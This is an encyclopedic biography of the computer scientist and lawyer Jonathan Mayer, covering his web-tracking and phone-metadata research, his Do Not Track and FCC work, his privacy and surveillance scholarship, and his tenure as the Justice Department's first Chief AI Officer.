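# Jonathan Mayer: his career in technology law, from Stanford to Princeton and the Justice Department

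## Who is Jonathan Mayer, and what did his research at Stanford find?

Jonathan Mayer is an American computer scientist and lawyer who works on technology and law, mostly on consumer privacy, national security and criminal procedure. He is an associate professor at Princeton University, with appointments in computer science and in its school of public and international affairs. In 2024 he became the first Chief AI Officer of the US Department of Justice, the official who coordinates the department's use of AI and manages its risks. He became known as a graduate student at Stanford, where he published measurements of how online advertising companies tracked people across the web.

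| Year | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Bachelor's degree, Princeton; begins graduate study at Stanford |
| 2013 | Law degree, Stanford (2012 in one account) |
| Before 2018 | Technology adviser to California's attorney general; chief technologist of the Federal Communications Commission's Enforcement Bureau; technology adviser to Senator Kamala Harris |
| 2018 | Doctorate in computer science, Stanford; joins the Princeton faculty |
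| 2024 | Chief science and technology adviser and Chief AI Officer, Department of Justice; afterwards returns to Princeton |

The date of the law degree is uncertain. Princeton University's *DOJ designates Mayer to serve as first chief science and technology adviser* gives 2013. Stanford Law School's *Jonathan Mayer, JD '12 (PhD '18) is the Justice Department's First AI Officer* gives 2012, and Princeton University's staff page lists both Stanford degrees under 2018. The best evidence favours 2013. In August of that year, Swire (2013), a law professor who chaired a standards group that included Mayer, congratulated him on receiving the degree "this year". Perlroth (2016), in *Who's Afraid of Jonathan Mayer?*, a profile that Princeton's alumni magazine first ran in January 2014, says he graduated "last spring".

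### Third-party tracking and browser fingerprinting

Most of Mayer's research at Stanford concerned third-party tracking, in which a company whose content, such as an advertisement, is embedded in many websites records a person's visits to them. For example, when a reader opens a newspaper's site, the browser fetches an advertisement from an advertising company's server. The request usually includes the address of the newspaper page. The company returns the advertisement with a cookie, a small file containing an identification number, which the browser stores. If the reader later looks up a symptom on a health site that uses the same advertising company, the browser requests another advertisement and sends back the cookie with the address of the health page. The company can then link the two visits, even though the reader never went to the company's own site and may not know it exists.

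The tracking industry often reassured people that its records carried a number rather than a name. *Third-Party Web Tracking*, a 2012 survey by Mayer and the Stanford computer scientist John Mitchell, argues that this offers little protection, because if a user's name leaks to a company even once, it can be attached to everything the company has already recorded and everything it records later. Mayer and Mitchell had tested signing up for and using 185 popular websites, and 113 of them (61%) passed a username or user ID to an outside company. Viewing a local advertisement on Home Depot's site sent the user's first name and email address to 13 companies.

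Mayer's 2009 undergraduate thesis at Princeton, written under the computer scientist Edward Felten, examined browser fingerprinting, which recognises a browser from its combination of settings and features. Fingerprinting stores nothing on the device, so users can't avoid it by deleting cookies. Mayer used scripts to read features such as the time zone, screen resolution, language and installed plug-ins, none of which identifies anyone alone, and tested how often the combination was unique. *Browser Fingerprinting* (2019), a survey of the field, reports that he found 1,278 of 1,328 browsers (96.23%) to be unique. *Fingerprinting the Fingerprinters* (2020) credits him with the first demonstration that such features could identify users.

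The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, soon ran a much larger test. In *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?*, Eckersley reported that 83.6% of the fingerprints collected from 470,161 browsers in early 2010 were unique. He also disputed part of Mayer's thesis. Mayer had argued that one can conclude almost nothing about worldwide uniqueness from uniqueness in a sample. If a fingerprint appears once among N browsers, its most likely frequency is 1 in N. With N at 1,328, about 750,000 browsers in a population of a billion would share that fingerprint.

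Eckersley accepted the formula for any one fingerprint but called the conclusion "wildly over-optimistic for privacy". In his sample, 392,938 fingerprints appeared exactly once. If each of them really had a frequency of 1 in N, many would have appeared more than once by chance and many others not at all, so a large share must be far rarer than that. Eckersley's mathematics seems right. But he declined to estimate a worldwide figure because his visitors were unusually technical and privacy-conscious, and later evidence supports caution about both samples. *Browser Fingerprinting* describes a 2018 study in which only 33.6% of 2,067,942 fingerprints from a popular French commercial site were unique.

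### What the tracking investigations found

At Stanford, Mayer built FourthParty, a Firefox browser extension that logs a page's web requests, cookies and many of its script calls in a searchable database. With it, he could check a company's claims about itself within hours.

The first results, in July 2011, concerned the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), a trade body whose website let people opt out of advertising based on their browsing. Mayer and two assistants, Jovanni Hernandez and Akshay Jagadeesh, examined what happened to members' tracking cookies when they opted out on the site or turned on Do Not Track, a browser signal that asks sites not to track the user. Hunton's *Stanford University Study Finds Online Tracking May Continue Even After Opt Out* reported that 64 of 75 members had tracking content to examine. About half left tracking cookies in place after the opt-out. MediaPost's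 *Ad Networks Continue Tracking Users Who Opt Out* put the number at 33, counting companies that set new cookies, while Asia IP's *Some web advertisers continue to track users who opt out* quoted Mayer as saying 32. At least ten companies removed the cookies even though their privacy policies didn't require it.

Most of the companies that kept their cookies had not broken any rule. Inside Privacy's *Preliminary Results Reported from Stanford "Tracking the Trackers" Study* pointed out that the NAI's code required members to stop targeting advertisements at people who opted out, but not to stop collecting data. The NAI's director made the same defence. Mayer objected that ordinary users could not be expected to know the difference. In remarks that Consumer Watchdog reproduced, he told reporters that it was "easy to misread these programs as a way to opt out of tracking".

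Eight companies were more legally exposed because their privacy policies promised to stop tracking. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act only against "unfair" or "deceptive" practices, and in tracking cases it generally relied on deception, meaning a broken promise. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate the eight. Mayer labelled the findings preliminary and the software experimental.

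Epic Marketplace, an advertising network, was among the NAI members missing from that study. Mayer examined it a week later and found that it was reading people's browsing history. At the time, browsers showed visited links in a different colour, so a script could put a long list of hidden links on a page and check which had changed colour. This practice, called history sniffing, let Epic detect visits to sites where it had no content. The company had also left its list of interest categories publicly accessible. The categories included menopause, getting pregnant, repairing bad credit and debt relief.

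Epic's chief executive published an angry denial, saying the company was not purposely tracking users and had stopped the practice. Mayer and Mitchell report that two other research groups confirmed the history sniffing on the day the company contested it. In December 2012 the FTC brought a case against Epic, citing Mayer's research, and the case ended in an order forbidding the company to sniff browsing history. Epic later went out of business, which Perlroth also credits to Mayer, though the only evidence in the profile is the sequence of events.

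In February 2012, Mayer reported that Google and several other advertising companies were using code to get past the cookie blocking in Apple's Safari browser. Safari blocked most third-party cookies by default, with an exception for companies to which the user had submitted a form. Google's code submitted an invisible form, which Safari treated as a user action, so it allowed the cookie. Mayer gave the finding to *The Wall Street Journal*, which published it on the front page. Google said the tracking was unintentional and the result of technical glitches. It paid $22.5 million to settle the FTC's charge that it had misled Safari users about their privacy, and in November 2013 another $17 million to settle with state attorneys general.

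Mayer and Mitchell's account of FTC practice helps explain the size of the federal penalty. A first offence almost always ends in a consent order with little or no payment, but breaking such an order can be costly. Google was already under a consent order from a 2011 case about its Buzz social network, so the FTC could seek a penalty based on the violation Mayer had found.

### Do Not Track

Such investigations caught one company at a time. In 2010 Mayer and Arvind Narayanan, then also a researcher at Stanford, had proposed a more general approach in *Do Not Track* (Mayer and Narayanan, 2010). They started from the view that no purely technical barrier could stop tracking, because the web offered too many ways to do it. Opt-out cookies were also inadequate, because a user had to set one for each company and never delete it.

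Their alternative was one extra line in the request that a browser sends for every page, such as "X-Do-Not-Track: 1". The line signals the user's wish not to be tracked but blocks nothing, so it works only if the company receiving it complies, either voluntarily or because industry rules or the law require it. To catch companies that didn't comply, Mayer and Narayanan envisioned automated monitoring for the script calls typical of tracking and for advertisements that looked targeted. They built two working prototypes, and in March 2011 they wrote a draft internet standard with Sid Stamm of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. By early 2012 four major browsers could send the signal, but only about twenty websites honoured it.

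A working group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, had to decide what companies must do when they received the signal. Its members included privacy advocates, browser makers and advertisers. Mayer wanted the signal to limit the collection of browsing data, while the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), an industry coalition, wanted it to limit particular uses of the data. In July 2013 the DAA proposed that companies stop retaining the web addresses a user had visited but continue recording the user's presumed interests, such as travel. The group rejected the proposal, according to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013).

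Mayer resigned at the end of that month. In his letter, which AdExchanger's *Jonathan Mayer To 'Do Not Track' Working Group* printed in full, he counted 10 meetings in person, 78 conference calls and 7,148 emails over two years. The work was 18 months late, and at least 23 contested issues were still open. He called the DAA's plan a radical reading of Do Not Track that did little for privacy. He was harsher about how the W3C ran the talks, writing "This is not process: this is the absence of process" and objecting that they had no firm base text, no clear rules of decision and no credible timetable.

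One member of the group disagreed, replying that several important isshad recently been resolved and that this was the wrong time to leave. The DAA withdrew in September. Its aims were opposed to Mayer's, but it shared his opinion of the procedure, and its withdrawal letter, which the Center for Digital Democracy published, quoted his resignation to support its own.

The W3C closed the group in January 2019 without finishing the standard, because too few companies were willing to honour the signal. Apple removed the Do Not Track setting from Safari that year, and Mozilla removed it from Firefox in 2025. Apple did so partly because scripts can read the setting and use it to help fingerprint a browser, a technique Mayer had studied as an undergraduate.

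A successor, the Global Privacy Control, works in the same way and has the legal backing that Mayer and Narayanan's design always needed. California treats the signal as a valid request to stop selling or sharing a person's data, and in 2022 the retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case there that was partly about its ignoring such requests. Colorado has required businesses to honour opt-out signals since July 2024, Connecticut since January 2025, and Delaware and Oregon since January 2026. Another California law will require browser makers to offer the setting from January 2027. But the laws are mainly about the sale of data and its use in targeted advertising, so a company that receives the signal can still collect a good deal of data.

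### The Firefox patch and the advertisers' case

In December 2012, while the W3C talks continued, Mayer proposed that Firefox refuse cookies from third parties whose own sites the user had never visited, much as Safari did, and he wrote the code himself. Mozilla accepted the patch for testing, then delayed its release in May 2013 and turned to the Cookie Clearinghouse, a project to keep lists of sites allowed or forbidden to set cookies. Mayer joined its advisory board. By 2020, according to *Fingerprinting the Fingerprinters*, both Safari and Firefox had adopted aggressive policies against third-party cookies.

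Mike Zaneis, general counsel of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, called Mozilla's original decision a "nuclear first strike". The industry argued that advertising pays for much of what people read for free, that targeted advertisements earn more than untargeted ones, and that publishers, shops and social networks depend on customer data. A browser that blocks that data by default would make the choice for everybody, including people who would accept tracking in exchange for free content. The industry also said that it already offered a choice. In an email to the W3C group, Zaneis (2012) wrote that more than 2 million Americans had used the DAA's opt-out page in the past year, and that over a trillion AdChoices icons, the small marks that link to it, appeared each month.

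The economic argument relied mostly on two studies. In an industry-funded 2009 paper, Howard Beales found that advertising based on browsing behaviour cost about twice as much as untargeted advertising and was about twice as effective. In a 2011 paper, Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker reported that advertising in the European Union became 65% less effective after member states adopted a 2002 privacy directive.

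Mayer and Mitchell acknowledged that third-party services "support free content" but criticized both studies. Beales had used data from a small group of networks that chose to take part and knew the study's purpose. They argued that he had also made the wrong comparison, because an advertiser who loses tracking will buy the next best option, such as a travel advertisement beside a travel article, rather than place advertisements at random. They objected to Goldfarb and Tucker's study because the directive had barely changed what European advertisers did, so it was unlikely to have caused a collapse. They also saw oddities in the survey data. For instance, after the directive, non-European advertisements appeared to work twice as well on European viewers as on anyone else.

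These criticisms weaken the claim that free content needs tracking, but they do not show that publishers would lose nothing without it. Mayer and Mitchell left that question open. They wanted policy to set a default that best satisfied users and websites taken together, with an easy way for the two to negotiate a different arrangement.

Mayer and Mitchell had better evidence on whether the industry offered users a real choice. In *Tracking the Trackers*, Hernandez, Jagadeesh and Mayer (2011) examined the self-regulatory programme and found the AdChoices icon on only 9.9% of third-party advertisements on the home pages of 500 popular US sites. (Zaneis's figure of a trillion icons came a year later, and a raw total cannot be compared with a percentage.) Mayer and Mitchell also cite a laboratory study by other researchers, in which none of the five people who tried the DAA's opt-out page understood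 what opting out would do. That sample is tiny, but in a large survey only 11% of respondents could correctly describe what a similar page offered.

### What telephone records reveal

In June 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden disclosed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' telephone metadata in bulk. These records show who called whom, when and for how long, but not what was said. US law protects them much less than it protects conversations, on the view that they are less sensitive. Felten, Mayer's former adviser, had told a court that they could be extremely revealing, and in December 2013 a federal judge took up this point when ruling that the programme was probably unconstitutional. In *MetaPhone* (2014), a post on Mayer's blog Web Policy, Mayer and Patrick Mutchler, another Stanford researcher, treated the disagreement as "at base, a factual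 dispute" that data could settle.

The researchers could not get the NSA's data, so they recruited volunteers. From November 2013, people could install MetaPhone, an Android app that sent their call and text logs to a Stanford server. It also sent information from their Facebook accounts, which the researchers could use to check their guesses. The app recorded both phone numbers and the time, direction and length of each call or text, but no audio or message text. According to PBS's *Your phone metadata is more revealing than you think*, 823 adults in 45 states, Washington and Puerto Rico took part over eight months, and their logs held 251,788 calls, 1,234,231 texts and 62,229 different phone numbers.

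Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell published the full results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016). They found it trivial to match numbers to names, since public directories and social networks list so many of them. They could also infer where people lived and whether they were in a relationship. The most striking results came from patterns of calls to businesses and clinics. The Stanford Daily reported that one volunteer had contacted several local neurology groups, a specialist pharmacy, a service for managing rare conditions and a drug company's hotline for multiple sclerosis. The researchers had not checked with the volunteer, so the diagnosis remained an inference, though a strong one. Other logs pointed to a heart condition, an abortion, the purchase of a rifle and plans to grow marijuana.

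The study also examined how many people the NSA programme could reach from one phone number. An analyst began with a suspicious "seed" number and moved outward in hops, first to every number in contact with it, then to every number in contact with those. The rules originally allowed three hops through five years of records, and the government later cut this to two hops and 18 months. The volunteers' records were densely interconnected, partly because strangers call the same voicemail services and customer lines, so each hop took in far more people than one might expect. The researchers estimated that even the tighter rules could expose about 25,000 people from a single seed. Mutchler told Stanford News (2016) that a shorter time window would reduce the number further.

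By then, Congress had passed a 2015 law that ended the NSA's own bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies, which had to answer queries of up to two hops. The paper's findings therefore applied to the new system as much as to the old one. They rest on what Mayer and his coauthors called a "small and unrepresentative dataset" of people who had agreed to hand over their logs. This limitation most affects the 25,000 estimate, which extrapolates from 823 volunteers to a national phone network. The inferences about illness and abortion depend much less on who volunteered, because a few clear cases are enough to show that call records alone can reveal such things.

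## What did he do at the FCC, in the Senate and as a Princeton professor?

Mayer took his first government post while still a student. From 2011 to 2012, according to Jose Rascon of the news site MeriTalk, he was a technology adviser at the California Department of Justice under Attorney General Kamala Harris. Harris was applying the California Online Privacy Protection Act to mobile apps. The act requires commercial websites and online services that collect personally identifiable information about Californians to post an easy-to-find privacy policy. In February 2012 Harris announced an agreement with the companies that run app stores. Consumer Watchdog said it let people read an app's privacy policy before downloading the app. Harris later sent warning letters to about 100 developers whose apps lacked a compliant policy, the law firm Wilson Sonsini reported. Mayer's post overlapped with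 this work in date and subject, but that doesn't show what he contributed.

In California, Mayer had got to know Travis LeBlanc, a senior adviser to Harris, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. By 2015 LeBlanc headed the Enforcement Bureau of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, television and internet providers. On 24 November 2015 the FCC announced that it had hired Mayer as the bureau's Chief Technologist. He was to be the technical lead for the bureau's investigations, *The Washington Post* reported in an article excerpted in Stanford CIS's *With this hire, the FCC could soon get tougher on privacy*. He covered cybersecurity, consumer privacy and network neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow down lawful content. He was on loan from Stanford and had not yet finished his doctorate.

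The advertising industry was wary of him. Mike Zaneis, who had opposed his Firefox patch, said in MediaPost's *FCC Hires Online Tracking Expert Jonathan Mayer* that regulators were hiring "very smart, but extremist, privacy advocates". The trade publication Fierce Network reported that a group of Republican senators had just accused the bureau of "fishing expeditions", meaning investigations of companies without tangible evidence of misconduct.

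### Verizon's supercookie

The bureau was already investigating a practice that Mayer had written about at Stanford. When a Verizon Wireless customer opened an unencrypted web page over the mobile network, Verizon added a line called a unique identifier header to the request. The header contained a string of characters that identified the customer. An advertiser could pay Verizon for information linked to the string, such as the customer's demographic group and area.

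Mayer explained the design in *How Verizon’s Advertising Header Works* (Web Policy, October 2014). Its main flaw was that every website a customer visited received the string and could use it to recognise them, even if the site did no business with Verizon. Deleting cookies made no difference, because Verizon inserted the string after the request had left the phone. Critics therefore called it a supercookie. Verizon's privacy settings seemed only to stop the company from selling information about the customer, and it still sent the string. Mayer pointed out that Verizon could have run the same business by encrypting the identifier differently for each request, so that websites could not link one visit to the next.

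Verizon told its critics that advertising companies were unlikely to use the string to build profiles. Mayer looked for a company that did. He wrote a program that visited popular websites twice, once with a Verizon header and once without, and cleared its cookies after each page. He then searched for long cookie values that reappeared only when the header was present. One belonged to Turn, an advertising company and Verizon partner, and it reappeared on more than a hundred pages. If a user deleted Turn's cookie, Turn looked up the Verizon string and restored the old identification number.

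He published the result in Web Policy's *The Turn-Verizon Zombie Cookie* in January 2015. More than thirty other businesses, including Google, Facebook and Walmart, had sent or received the restored number during his test, though he couldn't tell what they did with it. Opting out with Verizon didn't affect Turn's tracking. Opting out with Turn was scarcely better, because Turn recorded that choice in an ordinary cookie. When the user cleared the browser's cookies, only the tracking cookie came back.

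Turn's chief privacy officer defended the method to the news organisation ProPublica, saying the company was trying to use "the most persistent identifier that we can". Two days after Mayer's post, Turn said it would suspend the practice. EFF (2015) reported that Verizon agreed to a real opt-out soon afterwards, a day after members of the Senate Commerce Committee sent it a strongly worded letter.

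Mayer had also argued in the post that regulators could bring a good deception case against Verizon, because it had repeatedly misdescribed what the header and the opt-out did. The FCC settled its own case on 7 March 2016. The Enforcement Bureau found that Verizon began inserting the header in December 2012 but did not disclose it until October 2014 or add it to its privacy policy until March 2015. Verizon also inserted it into the traffic of government and business lines that were not eligible for its advertising programmes, according to Arnold & Porter's *FCC Fines Verizon Wireless US$1.35 Million for Use of Tracking Cookies* (2016). The company paid $1.35 million and accepted a three-year compliance plan. It had to obtain customers' explicit consent before sharing the identifier with other companies for targeted advertising, but within Verizon it could rely on an opt-out.

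The fine was about a seventeenth of what Google had paid the Federal Trade Commission over Safari. The consent rule mattered more, although Verizon was already sending the header to fewer companies by then.

Mayer's research clearly contributed to the case against Verizon. The bureau found that at least one advertising partner had restored deleted cookies, as he had reported. His part in the settlement is harder to establish. The FCC opened its investigation in December 2014, before he exposed Turn and almost a year before it hired him. In its press release, reprinted as *FCC Settles Verizon “Supercookie” Probe* (2016), the commission attributed the discovery about the partner to "news reports". LeBlanc (2016) said in *Crumbling the Supercookie, and Other Ways the FCC Protects Your Internet Traffic*, a conference talk he gave with Mayer, that "we required Verizon" to stop inserting the header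 without consent, but by "we" he meant the bureau.

### Privacy rules and the Senate

Mayer's role in the FCC's privacy rules for internet providers is better documented. In 2016 the commission proposed requiring providers to get customers' explicit consent before sharing information about them, which would have extended something like the Verizon terms to the whole industry. According to the Century Foundation's *Jonathan Mayer Wins 2017 Janice Nittoli "Forward Thinking" Award* (2017), he "contributed substantially" to writing the final rules. Congress repealed them in 2017.

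The foundation, a policy research organisation, gave Mayer $5,000 for a paper on what the states could do instead. He expected federal privacy enforcement to decline and wanted to use the states to test privacy and security policies. Some states, including California, have since taken roughly that approach by giving legal force to opt-out signals.

By then he was working for Harris again. She had entered the Senate in January 2017, and he advised her on technology law and policy until 2018, at first as a legislative fellow. Published accounts list data security, surveillance and net neutrality among his subjects, but don't mention any particular bill, hearing or letter.

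### Phone surveillance and government hacking

Mayer started at Princeton in 2018 as an assistant professor and became associated faculty at its Center for Information Technology Policy. Princeton Engineering's *Jonathan Mayer* also lists him as a William G. Bowen Presidential University Preceptor.

That June he testified to a House subcommittee about cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a phone tower so that nearby phones connect to them. Police use them to follow a suspect's phone or to list every phone in an area. Mayer (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jonathan Mayer*, explained that the devices exploit a weakness in the second-generation (2G) phone networks of the 1990s, where a phone cannot check that a tower is genuine. Newer networks have this check, but an attacker can jam them or instruct the phone to drop back to 2G, then intercept calls, texts and data. Criminals and foreign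 spies could do this as easily as the police, and they were very difficult to detect.

Mayer wanted Congress to attach security conditions to the roughly one billion dollars a year that the federal government was spending on mobile phones and service. He proposed this as a first remedy, ahead of any new regulation of the phone companies. Carriers would have to undergo regular audits, for example, and phones might warn their users before connecting to a 2G network.

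Mayer also argued that a local police department committed a crime whenever it switched on a simulator, even though it had bought the device lawfully. At least 73 state and local police agencies owned simulators, which the FCC had authorised manufacturers to sell to them. But a simulator has to transmit on frequencies that phone companies have paid for the exclusive right to use. Federal agencies were exempt from this restriction, while no FCC rule allowed state or local police to transmit on those frequencies.

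He regarded simulators as legitimate tools and asked Congress to legalise their use by local police, but only with a warrant. The 1986 statute on communications surveillance required officers only to certify that the device might produce relevant evidence. Mayer argued that every recent court decision had treated the use of a simulator as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which normally requires a warrant, and that the Justice Department already obtained warrants as a matter of policy. The department had not conceded that the Constitution required it to obtain them.

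He had taken up a similar question in "Government Hacking", a 2018 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. Investigators sometimes break into a suspect's computer remotely with malicious software. In one well-known operation, the FBI took over a child abuse website whose visitors used the anonymity network Tor, and sent their computers code that reported their internet addresses. Some judges held that this was not a search, because people routinely reveal their internet address to others and so cannot expect it to stay private.

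Mayer argued that these judges had considered only the information the government obtained. He read the Fourth Amendment as protecting the integrity of the device as well as the privacy of the data, so a breach of either is a search. An officer who breaks into a house to read a name that is also on the letterbox has still searched the house. On this view, hacking almost always requires a warrant, however little the software collects.

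He also recommended the stricter "super-warrant" that US law requires for wiretaps. Among other things, investigators must show that ordinary methods have failed or are unlikely to work, and must limit the collection of irrelevant material. The first part of his argument seems stronger, since it follows from how courts treat physical intrusions. The second is a proposal for what the law should be, and would slow some investigations.

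### Dark patterns

At Princeton, Mayer also returned to measuring the web. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), by Arunesh Mathur, Mayer and five colleagues, is a study of dark patterns, designs that push or trick users into decisions they might not otherwise make. One example is a countdown timer for an offer that continues after the timer runs out. The researchers built a program that moved through shopping sites like a customer, choosing products and adding them to the basket. They grouped the text it collected by similarity and examined the groups by hand.

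They found 1,818 dark patterns across about 53,000 product pages on about 11,000 shopping sites. Roughly 11% of the sites had them, and they were more common on popular sites. The team found outright deceptive messages on 183 sites. It also identified 22 companies that sold dark patterns to shops as ready-made features, and a regulator would have far fewer of these companies to pursue than shops. The counts are probably too low, because the method mainly detected patterns in text and would have missed many that depended on colour or layout.

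### Finding known images in encrypted messages

Mayer's most disputed research at Princeton concerned child sexual abuse material. Online services find known images mainly by hash matching, in which a program reduces each image to a short digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. The services use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture. But the service needs access to the image, and with end-to-end encryption only the sender's and recipient's devices have that access.

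One solution is to put the list on every phone and do the matching there, but offenders could then test their images against the list and alter any that matched. Anunay Kulshrestha, a doctoral student at Princeton, and Mayer tried to avoid this problem in *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (2021). They designed several systems, some of which kept the list secret. In these, the phone computes the image's hash and sends it to the service in encrypted form. The phone and the service then jointly compare the hash with the list without revealing either to the other side. This shows the service whether the image matched, but nothing about the content of images that didn't. The user need not be told the result. Kulshrestha and Mayer built and tested working versions and found them practical for mobile phones.

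They then warned against using them. In an opinion article in *The Washington Post* in August 2021, they explained that nothing in the design restricted it to child abuse images. A service could replace the list with one of banned political images, and because the list was secret, users would never know. A government could order a company to do this. They also worried that malicious users might send someone a picture made to trigger a match, and that harmless images might match by accident. If one harmless image in a million matched, a service carrying a billion images a day would wrongly flag a thousand of them.

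They wrote the article because Apple had announced a similar system two weeks earlier. Apple's version would check photographs that a user was about to upload to its iCloud storage service, not messages. Kulshrestha and Mayer's system judged each image separately, whereas Apple would be unable to see any flagged photograph until an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then review the matches and report confirmed abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports.

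Apple argued that these safeguards answered the objections. It put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year. It would use only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments, and it promised to refuse any demand to add other material. The threshold solves much of the problem of innocent matches. The promise is weaker, since a company can't always refuse a lawful order in a country where it sells phones. Kulshrestha and Mayer considered such demands the central danger, and Apple's design did not remove it.

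Child-safety groups supported the plan, which the head of the National Center called a "game changer". The groups argued that victims are harmed again each time someone shares a picture of their abuse, and that a company that cannot detect such pictures will leave them in circulation. They had reason for concern, since Apple had made 265 reports to the center in 2020, while Facebook had made more than 20 million.

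Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. The Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, called the decision to drop it disappointing and pressed Apple in 2023 to reconsider. Apple replied that scanning for one type of content could open the way to bulk surveillance. Kulshrestha and Mayer had made much the same argument against Apple's plan.

Mayer published *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023) with Kulshrestha and Sarah Scheffler, another Princeton researcher. The paper proposes ways for outsiders to check a hash-matching system while its list of hashes stays secret. Independent groups, such as child-safety organisations in several countries, could certify cryptographically that they had approved every hash on the list. The service could prove that a particular lawful image, such as a well-known protest photograph, was not on it. Users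 whose images had matched by mistake would eventually find out.

These checks would make secret misuse harder, but each has a gap. A government might pressure the certifying groups. The service can prove that an image is not on the list only if somebody thinks to ask about it. A user can learn of a false match only after the service has seen the picture. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer accepted that technology alone could not settle whether people should trust the list or the company running the system.

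## What powers did he have as the Justice Department's first Chief AI Officer?

Mayer started at the Justice Department at the end of January 2024. In a speech at Oxford that February, Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco said the department had appointed its first Chief AI Officer the month before, but she did not name him. The department announced Mayer's appointment on 22 February. He had committed to stay at least 12 months, according to Princeton University.

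Attorney General Merrick Garland gave Mayer two titles. As Chief Science and Technology Advisor, he advised Garland and other senior officials on cybersecurity, AI and other technical subjects, and led the effort to build the department's technical expertise. As Chief AI Officer, he worked on the department's own use of AI and reported to Monaco. According to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Designates Jonathan Mayer*, he served in the Office of Legal Policy, which develops the department's main policy initiatives.

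### Where his powers came from

The department created the advisory post itself, but it had to name a Chief AI Officer under Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which directed the White House budget office to require one at every agency. The officer was to promote innovation as well as manage risks. Large agencies also needed a board of senior officials, or something similar, to govern AI.

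The order left the details of the role to the budget office, whose director issued them on 28 March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10. Agencies had until 27 May to name their officers, according to the law firm Mintz's summary, *OMB Issues Guidance to Federal Agencies on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Garland had filled the post three months before that deadline, when the rules defining it were still in draft.

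Memorandum M-24-10 gave a Chief AI Officer 21 duties, most of which involved advice and coordination. Mayer had to advise the department's leaders on AI, maintain its AI use case inventory, write a plan for complying with the memorandum and develop an AI strategy. He could only make recommendations on budgets and hiring to the officials in charge. The Chief Information Officer, not Mayer, ran the department's computer systems and data, also served as Chief Data Officer, and collaborated closely with him on the inventory, according to the Department of Justice's *Chief Data Officer Annual Report* (2026).

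He had more authority over individual uses of AI. M-24-10 required extra safeguards for rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action that could significantly affect someone's rights or safety. Young listed many uses that agencies had to presume were in this category. As Chief AI Officer, Mayer could decide that a particular system didn't belong there or waive one of the safeguards for it. He could not delegate either decision and had to report each to the budget office within 30 days. He also had to set up controls to keep the department from using AI that broke the rules.

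### The Emerging Technology Board

Monaco had announced the Emerging Technology Board in November 2023, at an IBM security conference in New York. According to the Department of Justice's *Readout of Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco’s Trip to New York*, the board was meant to advise the department's leaders on the ethical and lawful use of AI. Biometric Update, a trade news site, noted that the announcement included no deadline. In her Oxford speech, Monaco still described the board as advising Garland and herself.

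By October 2024 the board had a larger role. The Department of Justice's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) describes a board that developed policy, reviewed individual uses of AI and ran the process for governing them. (OMB is the White House's Office of Management and Budget.) Twenty parts of the department had seats, including agencies that might want to use surveillance tools (the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Marshals Service and the Bureau of Prisons) and offices that were likely to question such tools (the Civil Rights Division and the Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties). Five more offices, including Garland's and Monaco's, regularly took part in meetings.

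Board members could vote, but the plan does not specify on what. When the board reviewed a particular use of AI, it gave advice and Mayer made the decision. He and the board together set the criteria for leaving a use out of the published inventory, and he had to certify that every omission met them.

Mayer chaired the board unless Monaco was present, a slightly larger role than M-24-10 had given him. Young had told agencies that the deputy head should chair the board, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair, and that they should not assign either role to anyone else. The full board, including the deputy head, had to meet at least twice a year. The department's arrangement could satisfy that rule if Monaco attended those two meetings.

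### How the department planned to review a facial recognition tool

Facial recognition was one of the few uses of AI for which the department already had a policy when Mayer arrived. In 2023 GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that three Justice Department agencies had no facial recognition policy addressing civil rights and civil liberties. A department-wide policy was behind schedule, and the department issued an interim one in December 2023. According to the department's *Shaping the Department’s Artificial Intelligence Efforts*, the interim policy was meant to ensure that officials used the technology effectively and to prohibit unlawful uses.

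In October 2024 the department was still working on a final version that would take account of M-24-10, and was also preparing broader guidelines on AI. Michelle Ramsden, a lawyer in its privacy office, said that month that a draft was complete and the department had begun consulting outside experts, according to Biometric Update's *US Justice developing AI use guidelines for law enforcement, civil rights*.

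The compliance plan described how the department planned to review all rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI. If the Marshals Service wanted software that compares a photograph of an unknown suspect with a database of faces, for example, it would first report the tool to the department and say whether it thought the use affected rights or safety. The board would review the report and discuss it with the Marshals Service. To find AI that agencies had failed to report, the board would also search the department's records of purchases, computer systems and privacy reviews.

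Mayer would then decide on the category. M-24-10 presumes that facial matching in law enforcement and any AI used to identify criminal suspects are rights-impacting. He could overturn the presumption only with a written risk assessment of that system and how the marshals would use it. The Department of Justice planned to keep the presumption unless unusual facts made a tool much less risky than others of its kind.

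The next step was an impact assessment, which the Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties would coordinate. The department modelled it on its existing privacy reviews. Under M-24-10, the marshals would have to state the tool's purpose and expected benefit, identify who could be harmed, and describe the quality and origin of its data. They would also have to consult affected communities. Because police can't consult a suspect about an investigation, Young suggested that they talk to a representative group instead. The marshals were not to use the tool if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks.

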